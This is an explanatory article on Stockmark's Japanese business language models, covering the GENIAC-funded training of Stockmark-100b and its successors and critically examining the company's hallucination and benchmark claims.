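# Stockmark-100b and its successors: Japanese business language models built with GENIAC support

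## What is Stockmark-100b, and how was it trained?

Stockmark-100b is a language model for Japanese and English with about 100 billion parameters. The Tokyo company Stockmark trained it from scratch in early 2024 and released it on 16 May of that year, calling it Stockmark-LLM-100b in its press releases. Stockmark wanted a model that businesses could trust, which it took to mean one that hallucinated less (presented fewer false or unsupported statements as fact). GENIAC, a Japanese government programme, subsidised the computing.

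Stockmark, founded in November 2016, sells software that finds and sorts business information. In early 2024 its main products were Anews, a service that classifies business news from about 35,000 sites in Japan and abroad, and Astrategy, a market research tool. According to Stockmark's *ストックマーク 1,000 億パラメータ規模の独自 LLM 開発を開始* (2024), the press release announcing the project, about a quarter of the companies in the Nikkei 225 share index were customers. GDEP's *暗黙知まで理解するLLMの実現をNVIDIA AI Enterpriseが後押しする* (2026), a vendor's case study, lists Stockmark's main businesses as Aconnect, an AI agent for manufacturers' research departments, and SAT, a service in which Stockmark's specialists help companies bring AI into their work.

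Before this model, the company had built a 1.4-billion-parameter model in August 2023 and the 13-billion-parameter Stockmark-13b that October. Stockmark-13b's developers wrote two papers about how they chose and cleaned its training text.

### The subsidy and the 90% target

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, with the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public agency that funds research. In *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024), dated 2 February, METI argued that Japan's access to generative AI might depend on whether its own companies could build it, and that getting enough computing power was a major obstacle for them. NEDO's role was to buy this computing power in bulk from Google Cloud. Under METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting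 the Development of Generative AI Foundation* (2023), small and medium-sized firms would receive a fixed amount of subsidy and large firms half the cost.

On the same day, 2 February, METI chose seven organisations: Stockmark, ABEJA, Preferred Elements, Sakana AI, Turing, the University of Tokyo, and the research body that includes the National Institute of Informatics. MLex's *Japanese AI startups chosen by METI to develop domestic generative AI* (2024) put the budget at 8.4 billion yen ($57 million). An even split would have been 1.2 billion yen each, which gives only a rough idea of Stockmark's share. The money covered only cloud fees, the sole eligible cost that *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, a METI official's presentation (Akimoto, 2025), lists for the first round, which ran from 15 February to 15 August 2024.

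Stockmark's stated goal was a hallucination "suppression rate" of 90% or more. In its summary of the project, METI defined success as at least 90% correct answers on a set of business questions where ChatGPT managed 40%, along with a score level with GPT-3.5 Turbo on JGLUE, a general test of Japanese comprehension. The 90% target therefore measured accuracy, which differs from avoiding hallucinations when a model is allowed to abstain by replying that it does not know. A model that answered 60 questions in 100 correctly and abstained on the rest would miss the target by 30 points without hallucinating, while a model that answered 90 correctly and invented the other ten answers would meet it.

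Stockmark argued that existing models did badly on business questions because their training text contained too little about business and recent events. To reach 90%, it planned to add more text of that kind, then make regular updates as the news changed.

### Parameters, tokens and the two kinds of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the function. In pretraining from scratch, they start at random values. The training program computes the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next in a real text, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

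Developers track progress through the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Omi, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *ビジネスのドメインに対応した日本語大規模言語モデルの開発*, measured a loss of 2.11 for Stockmark-13b on text from its business corpus. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 12%, which is far better than chance because there are thousands of candidate tokens.

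A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may well be another question. The developers then train the model further on example requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning.

Stockmark trained its GENIAC model from random starting values rather than using continual pretraining, a cheaper method in which a developer trains someone else's finished model further on new text. Its own researchers had seen a drawback of this choice. In *Pretraining and Updates of Domain-Specific LLM*, Takahashi, Omi and colleagues (2024) found that some Japanese models built on Meta's Llama 2 beat Stockmark-13b when the answer had to come from a supplied document. They suspected that those models had better general comprehension because Llama 2 was trained on more text.

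### The recipe from Stockmark-13b

The developers assembled 220 billion tokens of Japanese text for Stockmark-13b. About a fifth was business or technical text, with 34.8 billion tokens from patent documents and 9.1 billion from what Takahashi and colleagues call the Curated Business Corpus. To build that corpus, they collected public web pages from before October 2023 and kept those whose address matched a listed pattern or whose text contained at least one listed cue word. The lists covered fields such as chemistry, materials, engineering and economics, along with current affairs and social trends. Stockmark has not published the corpus. The rest of the training text was general, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from existing collections derived from it.

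The developers cleaned the text in three steps. First, they used a language detector to remove pages that were not Japanese, with a second detector for doubtful cases. Next, they dropped texts made up only of dates, menu fragments or web addresses, and texts without the Japanese full stop. Requiring the full stop also removed stray English. Finally, they deleted duplicate documents and any sentence that occurred more than 15 times. Both duplicate checks required an exact match, so a wire story that two newspapers ran with one word changed would have been kept as two documents.

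The model was trained on this collection once, except for the business corpus and Wikipedia, which were used twice. Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that Wikipedia is clean and covers many business-relevant topics, and that giving good text more weight would reduce the effect of noisy text from the open web. The repetition raised the business pages from 4.1% of the training text to 7.8%. Training took 30 days on 16 Amazon cloud machines with Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

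Omi and colleagues also tested the kind of updating that the GENIAC plan would call for. The model's loss was 2.25 on business pages from October and November 2023, which it had never trained on, compared with 2.11 on older pages. Further training on the new pages alone lowered their loss to 2.05 but raised the loss on the old ones to 2.19, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Adding older pages equal to 30% of the volume of the new ones prevented nearly all of this forgetting, with losses of 2.04 on new pages and 2.12 on old. The test covered one update with two months of news, whereas a company that sells current information would need to repeat the process indefinitely. The GENIAC project also included further pretraining of this kind, but NEDO's summary of the outcome, *厳密さが要求されるビジネス用途におけるハルシネーションを大幅抑止した基盤モデル*, contains no result for it.

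### What changed at 100 billion parameters

Stockmark again used the Llama 2 architecture, Meta's published arrangement of layers and operations, and started training from random values. The training text grew to 910 billion tokens, and for the first time much of it was English, sampled from the open dataset RedPajama with its books left out. Stockmark itemises the Japanese text on the model's download page, and the breakdown can be compared with the Stockmark-13b figures from Omi and colleagues.

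| Japanese text, billions of tokens | Stockmark-13b | Stockmark-100b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockmark's business web pages | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Patents | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| CC100 (filtered web text) | 10.9 | none listed |
| mC4 (filtered web text) | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Common Crawl | 112.9 | 203.7 |
| Total | 221.9 | 304.1 |

Nearly all the growth came from the general web. The business pages shrank a little, which stricter cleaning or a different way of cutting text into tokens could explain. The release announcement, *ストックマーク 1,000 億パラメータ規模の独自 LLM を公開* (2024), described the pretraining as centred on Japanese business text that Stockmark had collected itself. That description fits poorly with the data, since the business pages make up 2.9% of the Japanese collection and about 1% of the 910 billion tokens. Doubling their weight again would raise the latter share to roughly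 2%. Even with patents included, business and technical text fell from 20% of the Japanese data for Stockmark-13b to 15%.

At a GENIAC meeting on 21 May 2024, Takahiro Omi of Stockmark said the team had raised the proportion of Japanese to English in the later part of training because the loss had at first fallen more slowly than expected (GENIAC, 2024). Stockmark's slides for that meeting give figures of 600 billion and 310 billion tokens, which fit a two-stage run with the switch about two thirds of the way through. If training passed over the Japanese collection once, the other 600 billion or so tokens were English.

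It is hard to tell whether changing the data mixture helped. Loss depends on the text as well as the model, and Japanese tokens may be easier or harder to predict than English ones, so the loss curve can bend at the switch even if the model gets no better or worse. A second run on the original mixture would have settled the question, but it would have been too expensive.

### Failures, networks and 1.3-terabyte checkpoints

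Kosuke Arima, Stockmark's chief technology officer, said in the release announcement that the team kept running into problems it had not seen at the ten-billion-parameter scale. Memory is a large part of the reason. Stockmark trained the model on 48 of Google Cloud's A3 machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model's 96.2 billion parameters (the exact count on its download page) alone need about 192 gigabytes at two bytes each.

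Training needs much more memory than that. According to Stockmark's slides, a checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can restart after a crash, was 1.3 terabytes, or about 14 bytes per parameter. That is consistent with the usual practice of storing a high-precision copy of each parameter and two running averages used to calculate its next adjustment. This data alone would fill the memory of 17 chips, and no single node could hold it.

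The model therefore has to be split across machines that constantly exchange results. Stockmark used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for dividing one model among many chips, and GPUDirect-TCPX, Google's method of passing data between chips in different nodes without going through the main processor's memory. Networking and checkpoint size were both items on Stockmark's slide about the step from 13 to 100 billion parameters. Saving checkpoints often ties up storage and the network, but saving them rarely means that a crash loses more work, and each hour lost on this cluster is 384 chip-hours.

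Crashes did occur during training. Omi advised the next group of GENIAC developers to assume that some processes would stop, and to plan in advance how to detect this, restart automatically and deal with failed nodes. He also warned them that the work was hard "both mentally and physically". Other developers at the same meeting had faced similar problems. ABEJA reported node failures and communication errors, and Preferred Elements described repeated interruptions from Google Cloud's maintenance and faults.

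### An estimate of the computing

The published numbers allow a rough calculation of how long the training took. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 100 billion parameters × 910 billion tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

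An H100 can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs are much slower because chips spend some of the time idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 40% of peak, 384 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and finish training in roughly 42 days.

The 40% figure is a reasonable assumption. Another GENIAC participant trained a 172-billion-parameter model on H100s with the same software, and NVIDIA reports that each chip ran at 400 trillion operations a second, almost exactly 40% of its peak. The estimate would be 55 days at 30% and 33 days at 50%. All three estimates fit within the 91 days between the start of the project and the release, though they leave out restarts and lost work.

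### Nine tokens per parameter

Stockmark-100b was trained on about nine tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb recommends about 20. The rule comes from experiments at DeepMind in 2022, in which researchers trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the combination that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. The results indicated that as the amount of computing grows, model size and the amount of training text should increase in proportion.

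With the computing estimated above, the rule would have favoured a model of about 67 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Stockmark-13b, at 17 tokens per parameter, had been close to the recommended ratio. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest comparison from the same GENIAC round, a Japanese model from Preferred Elements that was also trained from scratch. It has the same number of parameters as Stockmark-100b but was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is also close to the recommended ratio.

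Stockmark-100b's extra size probably did little harm in training, because loss changes slowly around the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and a model 50% larger than the ideal is only slightly worse. The size matters more after training, because a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 50% more computing than a 67-billion-parameter one for every token it generates. Stockmark couldn't easily have trained a smaller model for longer. It had committed to the 100-billion scale when it took the grant, and it had 304 billion tokens of Japanese, so a longer run would have meant more English or repeated passes over the same pages. The rule also applies to loss on text in general, so it doesn't directly predict how many business facts a model will get right, which was what Stockmark had promised to improve.

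### From pretrained model to question answering

Instruction tuning was a small job by comparison. LLM-jp, a Japanese research group that catalogues the country's models, lists the method as LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains only small matrices added beside them. Stockmark's published file of these matrices is 4.09 gigabytes, about 2% of the size of the model it modifies.

The examples came from ichikara-instruction, a set of requests and answers written by people in Japanese. The research institute RIKEN led that project with several companies, and RIKEN AIP (2023) lists Stockmark among them. Stockmark chose this set while tuning Stockmark-13b, when only 1,003 examples were ready. Omi and colleagues got better results on business questions with it than with translated English sets of 15,000 to 89,000 examples. They attributed this to noise from clumsy machine translations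 and topics unfamiliar in Japan, which they said can damage knowledge the model gained in pretraining. The tuned Stockmark-100b can handle up to 4,096 tokens at a time, including the question, any document supplied with it and the answer.

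## Does Stockmark-100b hallucinate less on business questions?

When Stockmark released Stockmark-100b in May 2024, it announced that it had greatly reduced hallucination. Its evidence was that the model correctly answered 90% of Stockmark Business Questions, a set of 50 Japanese questions the company wrote. This result is decent evidence that the model knew more recent business facts than OpenAI's models did, but weak evidence about how often it made up answers when it didn't know.

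In its summary of the project, NEDO reported the 90% score, called it far better than ChatGPT's, and concluded from this that Stockmark had succeeded in suppressing hallucination.

Stockmark's download page for the tuned model lists scores of 0.80 for Stockmark-13b and 0.42 for GPT-3.5-turbo. *GENIAC*, Stockmark's slides for the developers' meeting that month, adds a score of 0.64 for GPT-4-turbo and gives GPT-3.5-turbo 0.44 instead of 0.42, a difference of one question.

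| Model | Score | Right out of 50 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockmark-100b | 0.90 | 45 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Stockmark-13b | 0.80 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.64 | 32 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (slides) | 0.44 | 22 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (download page) | 0.42 | 21 | 0.29 to 0.56 |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range that could plausibly contain a model's true accuracy, since a score on only 50 questions depends partly on chance.

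### How Stockmark marked the answers

Stockmark first used the test on its 13-billion-parameter model, Stockmark-13b. *Pretraining and Updating Language- and Domain-specific Large Language Model* (Takahashi, Omi and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper on that model, describes the procedure. The questions cover current affairs, companies, social issues and business trends. Some ask for a fact, such as which country joined NATO in April 2023, and others for an explanation, such as what a dark store is.

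The researchers tested the model in three settings. In the first, the model sees only the question and must answer from what it learned in training. In the second, it also gets the text of the highest-ranked usable page from a search engine, which may not contain the answer. In the third, it gets a page that a person chose because it contains the answer. Every page was cut to 1,000 characters.

One language-processing researcher then marked each answer right or wrong. A right answer had to address the question without factual errors and follow any instruction in it, such as to give only one example. The researcher ignored repeated sentences. Takahashi and colleagues don't mention a second judge or any attempt to hide which model wrote each answer. They reasonably preferred a human judge because the usual automatic measures compare wording and are poor at detecting factual errors. But each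 question is worth 0.02, so a few borderline decisions could change a score noticeably.

One of the questions was which two American banks failed in March 2023. Stockmark-13b correctly named Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Three other Japanese models of similar size named pairs drawn from Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Citigroup, none of which had failed. Hallucinations like these worry business users because the answers are fluent and specific, and the banks are real.

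### What 50 questions can establish

The interval for Stockmark-100b doesn't overlap with GPT-4-turbo's, but it overlaps a good deal with Stockmark-13b's. If the models answered the same 50 questions, a more precise comparison would count only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Stockmark-100b answered 13 more questions correctly than GPT-4-turbo and got only five wrong. In the least favourable case for Stockmark-100b, the two models missed entirely different questions, so there were 18 questions that only Stockmark-100b got right and five that only GPT-4-turbo got right. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. Against Stockmark-13b, the most favourable case is five questions that only Stockmark-100b got right and none that only Stockmark-13b got right, and chance would produce a result that extreme about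 6% of the time. So whichever questions each model missed, the lead over GPT-4-turbo is too large to attribute to sampling error, but the lead over Stockmark-13b is not.

This calculation accounts only for chance variation, and Stockmark didn't draw its questions at random. It chose both the test topics and the keywords it used to collect business pages for training, and both lists include current affairs and social trends. A test written by a law firm or a hospital might have produced a different ranking.

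Outsiders can rerun the test only in part, and would probably have to write their own answer key. The question file in Stockmark's public dataset, *business-questions*, is 4.59 kilobytes, or about 92 bytes per question. A Japanese character normally takes three bytes, so each entry has room for a short question and almost nothing else.

### The scores don't agree with each other

Stockmark's published scores for Stockmark-13b on this test range from 0.70 to 0.90, and the choice of instruction-tuning data probably explains much of the difference. Omi and colleagues tuned the same pretrained model on four datasets. It scored 0.86 with ichikara, which was written by people in Japanese, and 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70 with three datasets translated from English. To compare it with other companies' open models under equal conditions, they tuned every model on alpaca, one of the translated datasets. Stockmark-13b's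 score in that comparison is therefore 0.80, while GPT-3.5-turbo's is 0.42.

The download page for Stockmark-100b lists the same two numbers, with 0.80 as the score for "stockmark-13b-instruct". But according to Omi and colleagues, the model released under that name is the ichikara version, which scored 0.86. Stockmark appears to have reused the figures from the alpaca comparison. There seems to be no published explanation.

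Takahashi and colleagues report the 0.90, again for a version tuned on ichikara, which by then had grown from about 1,000 examples to about 10,000. Stockmark also tuned the 100-billion-parameter model on ichikara, so the fair comparison is 0.90 for the large model against 0.86 or 0.90 for the small one. The large model has more than seven times as many parameters and gets either two more questions right or the same number. The extra size may still help, but this test could show little improvement because the small model already gets 45 out of 50 questions right.

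The discrepancy for GPT-4 matters more. Takahashi and colleagues tested gpt-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, and it scored 0.78 without documents. In its slides, Stockmark reported a score of 0.64 for GPT-4-turbo, seven fewer correct answers, without specifying the version. Stockmark appears not to have published a reason for this gap either. OpenAI's model, the prompt or the judge may have changed. The questions may have changed too, since Stockmark uploaded the current file some months after it created the dataset's page.

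If 0.78 is the better estimate, Stockmark-100b led GPT-4 by six questions instead of 13. The probability that chance alone would produce a lead of six is between about 3% and about 21%, depending on which questions each model missed. The claim to have beaten GPT-4 thus depends on the lower of two GPT-4 scores that nobody has reconciled. The lead over GPT-3.5-turbo is safer, because the highest score that Stockmark reported for any version of that model without documents is 0.54.

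### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

OpenAI's models failed the question about the two banks in different ways. In the test by Omi and colleagues, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo abstained, replying that it had no specific information. In the test by Takahashi and colleagues, the January 2024 version named "Regional Asahi Bank" and "Centry National Bank". Both replies score zero, although only the second is a hallucination.

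Stockmark said in the press release that its model replies that it doesn't know when it cannot answer. It didn't say how often the model does this, and no figure seems to have appeared since. The prompt for questions without documents, as Takahashi and colleagues translate it, asked only for a brief answer. The prompt for questions with documents told the model to point out if the article lacked the answer, and then to answer anyway from its own knowledge.

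Accuracy still limits how often a model can have hallucinated, because it can't have invented the answers that the judge marked right. Even if Stockmark-100b invented answers to all five questions it failed, GPT-4-turbo would have had to abstain on at least 13 of its 18 failures to hallucinate as rarely, and GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 24 of its 29. This is possible, because many of the questions concern recent events and OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions of that kind. But only a very cautious model would abstain that often, so Stockmark's claim is more likely true than not on these 50 questions.

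The score doesn't show how the model behaves on questions it can't answer, and five failures would be too few to tell even if Stockmark published them. Customers are also likely to ask harder questions than "What is carbon neutrality?". When a researcher at a chemicals company asks about an obscure supplier, the model may not know the answer most of the time. The useful number is then the share of failures in which the model admits that it doesn't know.

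*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring by accuracy alone also gives developers a reason to build models that guess. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and an abstention is worth nothing. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that never abstains. The paper proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

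With such penalties, the published scores give only a range for each model, because it isn't known how often each abstained. If each wrong answer lost one point, Stockmark-100b would score 40 to 45 points and GPT-4-turbo 14 to 32, so Stockmark-100b would win in every case. If each lost three points, the ranges would be 30 to 45 and −22 to 32, and GPT-4-turbo could narrowly win if it abstained on all its failures and Stockmark-100b never abstained. Models that knew the penalty might also have answered differently.

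Stockmark had a better in-house test, a set of 100 questions for checking the summaries in its search product. Nakao (2024), a Stockmark product manager, described it in the talk *LLM開発・活用の舞台裏@2024.04.25*, three weeks before the release. The set contained the 50 business questions and 50 others, some of which have no answer. People and GPT-4 marked the results, and Nakao warned that GPT-4 sometimes marked them wrongly. The talk gives no overall scores.

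One of Nakao's examples shows that even a correct answer can contain a hallucination. Asked for three general chemical manufacturers in Japan, the system named Mitsui Chemicals, Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings and Sumitomo Chemical. The source it cited for each was an article about sound-absorbing material made from recycled plastic bottles, which didn't mention the three companies, according to GPT-4's assessment. This answer could pass an accuracy test even though it fails someone who relies on the citations.

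### How much of the lead is fresh knowledge?

Much of the gap between Stockmark's models and GPT-3.5-turbo may be due to when their training data ends. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo, well before the bank failures or the NATO accession of April 2023. A model can't name banks that failed after its cutoff, however well it reasons. Stockmark-100b's web text runs to early 2024, according to Stockmark's page for the pretrained model.

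To measure the strength of this effect, Takahashi and colleagues wrote ten further questions on topics from October and November 2023 that people had begun to look up much more often than in September. Stockmark-13b, whose training data included business pages only up to September, got three right. After continual pretraining on pages from those two months, it got nine right. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but the improvement is large, and the added text was the only change to the model.

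The update did little damage to older knowledge. Accuracy on the original 50 questions was 0.92 when the researchers mixed in few or no older pages, and 0.90 when they mixed in more. The model's loss did show some forgetting, but either it was too slight to affect accuracy on this test or the test was too small to detect it.

The ability to add recent facts is an advantage for a company that sells news, but it doesn't teach a model to recognise questions it can't answer. The advantage is also temporary, because an update can't cover later events. Stockmark-13b's score of three out of ten shows how a model does on questions about events after its last update.

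Research from outside the company supports Stockmark's broader argument that models need more Japanese text to answer Japanese questions. Ueki, Kawabata and colleagues (2025), in *時事情報に関する日本語 QAベンチマーク『ニュース Q』*, built a test from 769 multiple-choice news questions written by editors at the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper. They didn't test a Stockmark model, but compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Swallow, a version that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text. At 70 billion parameters, the extra training raised accuracy from 64.7% to 73.2%. Accuracy rose 11 points on questions about events within Japan but didn't improve on those about purely foreign events.

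In the same results, GPT-4o scored 81.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.2%, both well ahead of Swallow, which makes it less likely that a specialised Japanese model will beat the large general ones. People who could search the web and read the original articles scored 93%, compared with 52% from memory, which suggests that looking up missing facts works better than remembering more of them.

### When the model can read a document

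Businesses often use language models this way, with retrieval supplying the facts. Stockmark also said in the press release that it would build Stockmark-100b into Anews and turn the product into a retrieval platform covering customers' internal documents. The scores from Takahashi and colleagues for this kind of use are less favorable to Stockmark-13b.

| Model | No document | Page chosen by hand | Page found by search |
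| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockmark-13b | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Swallow-13b | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| ELYZA-japanese-13b | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Given a page that contained the answer, Llama 2 went from 12 right answers to 42 and drew level with Stockmark-13b. Stockmark-13b did worse with a page than without one, getting three fewer questions right when a person chose the page and eight fewer when a search engine did. The prompt told the model to prefer the article to its own memory, which may have led it to misread the page and drop answers it would otherwise have got right. This guess fits its results on seven general Japanese tasks, where it averaged 0.55 against 0.61 for Swallow-13b and 0.68 for nekomata-14b, another Japanese model built on a foreign one.

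GPT-4 outscored Stockmark-13b by five questions when the models were given hand-picked pages and by six when they were given search results. These margins are no more reliable than Stockmark-100b's lead over Stockmark-13b, but without documents, Stockmark-13b had scored higher than GPT-4. Stockmark-100b's extra parameters and English training text may have made it better at reading documents, but Stockmark published no scores with documents when it released the model, so the test results don't show whether they did.

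The other quality score in the release is weak evidence of factual accuracy. It comes from the Japanese Vicuna QA Benchmark, a set of open-ended requests with no fixed answers, and a well-written answer to such a request can still contain invented facts. Stockmark-100b averaged 5.97, ahead of Swallow-70b at 5.59 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, at 5.08. Stockmark left out the categories that need calculation or coding and used the remaining 60 questions. That is reasonable for a model meant to discuss business news, but it means the scores don't measure general ability.

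### Later work on invented details

Stockmark's researchers returned to the problem in *継続事前学習による LLMの知識獲得* (Takahashi, Omi and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for teaching a model the knowledge of a particular company. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model from LLM-jp further on Japanese papers about language processing and marked its answers to 100 questions by hand. It got 38% right before the extra training and between 44% and 76% afterwards, depending mostly on the instruction tuning.

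Accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% with ichikara, the set that Stockmark had used for Stockmark-100b. It was 45% to 48% with examples that another model had generated from the papers after being shown a sample from ichikara. When that model worked from the papers without a sample, accuracy reached 65% to 72%, and combining all three sets gave 72% to 76%. The researchers attributed the low scores to invented specifics, such as figures and the names of organisations. For example, the ichikara version credited a government research institute with JParaCrawl, a collection of Japanese and English sentence pairs that was actually gathered by the telecommunications company NTT. So a model can be trained on the right material and still invent plausible details after tuning. The experiment used a different model and subject, so it doesn't show that Stockmark-100b did the same, but it is a reason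 not to assume that business text and a good set of general examples are enough to prevent it.

In GDEP's 2026 case study, two years after the model's release, Stockmark's chief technology officer, Arima, said that the company had not yet solved hallucination. Arima described suppressing it as central to the company's plans and promised to keep working towards 100%.

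## How did the later models change the approach?

After Stockmark-100b, Stockmark shifted its focus from models that recall business facts to models that read documents such as slides, reports and drawings, where the meaning depends on tables, charts and layout. Its models needed to improve at reading, since Stockmark-13b had answered fewer questions correctly when given a relevant page than when answering from memory. The company also came to rely more on other developers' models. It trained the Stockmark-2 family from scratch but used Alibaba's Qwen models to generate training examples, and in March 2026 it released a document model built directly on Qwen.

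According to NEDO's summary of the second GENIAC project, *ハルシネーションを抑止したドキュメント読解基盤モデルの構築*, Stockmark first trained a text model on Japanese, English and code, then trained it further on images of documents. The purpose was to make companies' document work more efficient.

### A second text model from scratch

Stockmark-2-100B has 96 billion parameters, like its predecessor, but Stockmark trained it on about twice as much text. Stockmark trained the beta version of early 2025 on 1.5 trillion tokens, according to Omi's *Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct-beta*, and the finished version on 2 trillion. NVIDIA's *Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct* (2025) dates the finished version to 24 September 2025. The training data for both versions was 60% English, 30% Japanese and 10% programming code.

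Japanese had made up about a third of the first model's training text, so its share fell slightly while the amount doubled to about 600 billion tokens. Stockmark doesn't appear to have explained the mixture, but one likely reason is a limited supply of Japanese text, since the company had only 304 billion tokens of cleaned Japanese in 2024. English text also raised the total, and Stockmark's researchers had suspected that training on more text helps a model read documents. The finished model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, up from nine and close to the usual rule of thumb.

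Instruction tuning changed more. Stockmark had tuned the first model on requests and answers written by people, but it tuned the beta on synthetic Japanese examples generated with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Synthetic examples are cheap, and a developer can produce them in any format, but the new model is trained to imitate any false statements in Qwen's answers. Stockmark's later experiment with language-processing papers suggests that the way a developer generates the examples matters too, but Omi's description of the beta doesn't explain how Stockmark prompted Qwen.

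For the September version, Stockmark added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Let p be the probability that the model gives an answer, and p₀ the probability it gave that answer before this stage. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. In practice this makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A developer could use it against hallucination by including pairs in which "I don't know" beats an invented answer. Stockmark describes the aim of its tuning only as following instructions better.

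The September version also accepts about 32,000 tokens at a time, roughly eight times as many as the first model. Long inputs take up memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. In Stockmark-2-100B, the 72 attention heads, which are the parts that use these results, share eight sets of them. With the usual 128 numbers per head, a full input needs about 11 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 100 if each head had its own set.

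Stockmark reports an average of 7.87 out of 10 on Japanese MT-bench, up from 7.71 for the beta. In this test, another AI model grades answers to open-ended requests. Mathematics rose from 7.01 to 7.57 and coding from 6.73 to 7.07, while reasoning fell from 5.85 to 5.45. The standard test has only ten questions in each category, so these changes could easily be noise. The seven categories Stockmark lists average 7.74, which suggests that the published average also includes the test's eighth category, writing, at about 8.8. These scores don't measure how often the model invents facts, and the model's download page has no score on Stockmark Business Questions.

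### How Stockmark-2-VL-100B reads a page

Stockmark released its vision-language model, Stockmark-2-VL-100B, in June 2025, according to GDEP. Its design follows LLaVA-OneVision, an openly published method for attaching an image encoder to a language model.

Software first cuts the page image into tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and adds a reduced copy of the whole page. The tiles are necessary because 10-point type would be less than five pixels tall on an A4 page shrunk to 384 pixels high. The image encoder, Google's SigLIP2, divides each tile into squares 14 pixels wide and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers representing its contents. Google trained SigLIP2 to match images with descriptions in many languages. In Stockmark's trials, it worked better than the older SigLIP that LLaVA-OneVision uses.

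The language model can't use these vectors directly, because it has learned to work with vectors that represent tokens of text. A small two-layer network, the connector, converts them. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and produces its answer one token at a time, usually after writing out some reasoning.

Stockmark started with random values, so the connector had to learn the conversion entirely from examples. According to NEDO, the training set had 10 million image-text pairs, including Stockmark's own document data. Some of the data was synthetic, generated with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. Stockmark had also used a small Qwen model in place of its own while testing designs and data.

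Stockmark says the underlying text model is the beta, which was pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, whereas NEDO describes training on 2 trillion tokens before the image training. NEDO may have combined the totals for two versions.

Stockmark researchers 會田, 陳 and colleagues observed in *Large Vision Language Modelへの文書画像内テキスト埋め込みの検証* that even models of GPT-4o's class sometimes hallucinate by misreading small or decorative characters on crowded business pages. If a model reads an 8 as a 3, its answer will be wrong however well it reasons. They proposed extracting the text and its position from the PDF file, where it is often stored, and giving the model both the text and the image. In Stockmark's published instructions for Stockmark-2-VL-100B, the model receives only the image and the question.

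### Two wins and a loss against GPT-4o

Stockmark compared the model with GPT-4o and three smaller Japanese models on three document tests. BusinessSlideVQA, which Stockmark built, has 220 questions about slides that Japanese companies released. For JChartQA, Stockmark took 100 questions at random from an English chart test and translated the questions and the charts. JDocQA, which other researchers built, has 1,175 questions about documents from Japanese public bodies.

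| Model | BusinessSlideVQA (score) | JChartQA (share correct) | JDocQA (score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockmark-2-VL-100B | 4.2 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 4.1 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| sarashina2-vision-14b | 3.3 | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B | 2.8 | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| llm-jp-3-vila-14b | 2.0 | 0.23 | 2.5 |

NEDO's summary cites the model's two wins over GPT-4o but omits its loss on JDocQA, the only one of the three tests that Stockmark didn't construct or translate. Stockmark's page for the model includes the loss.

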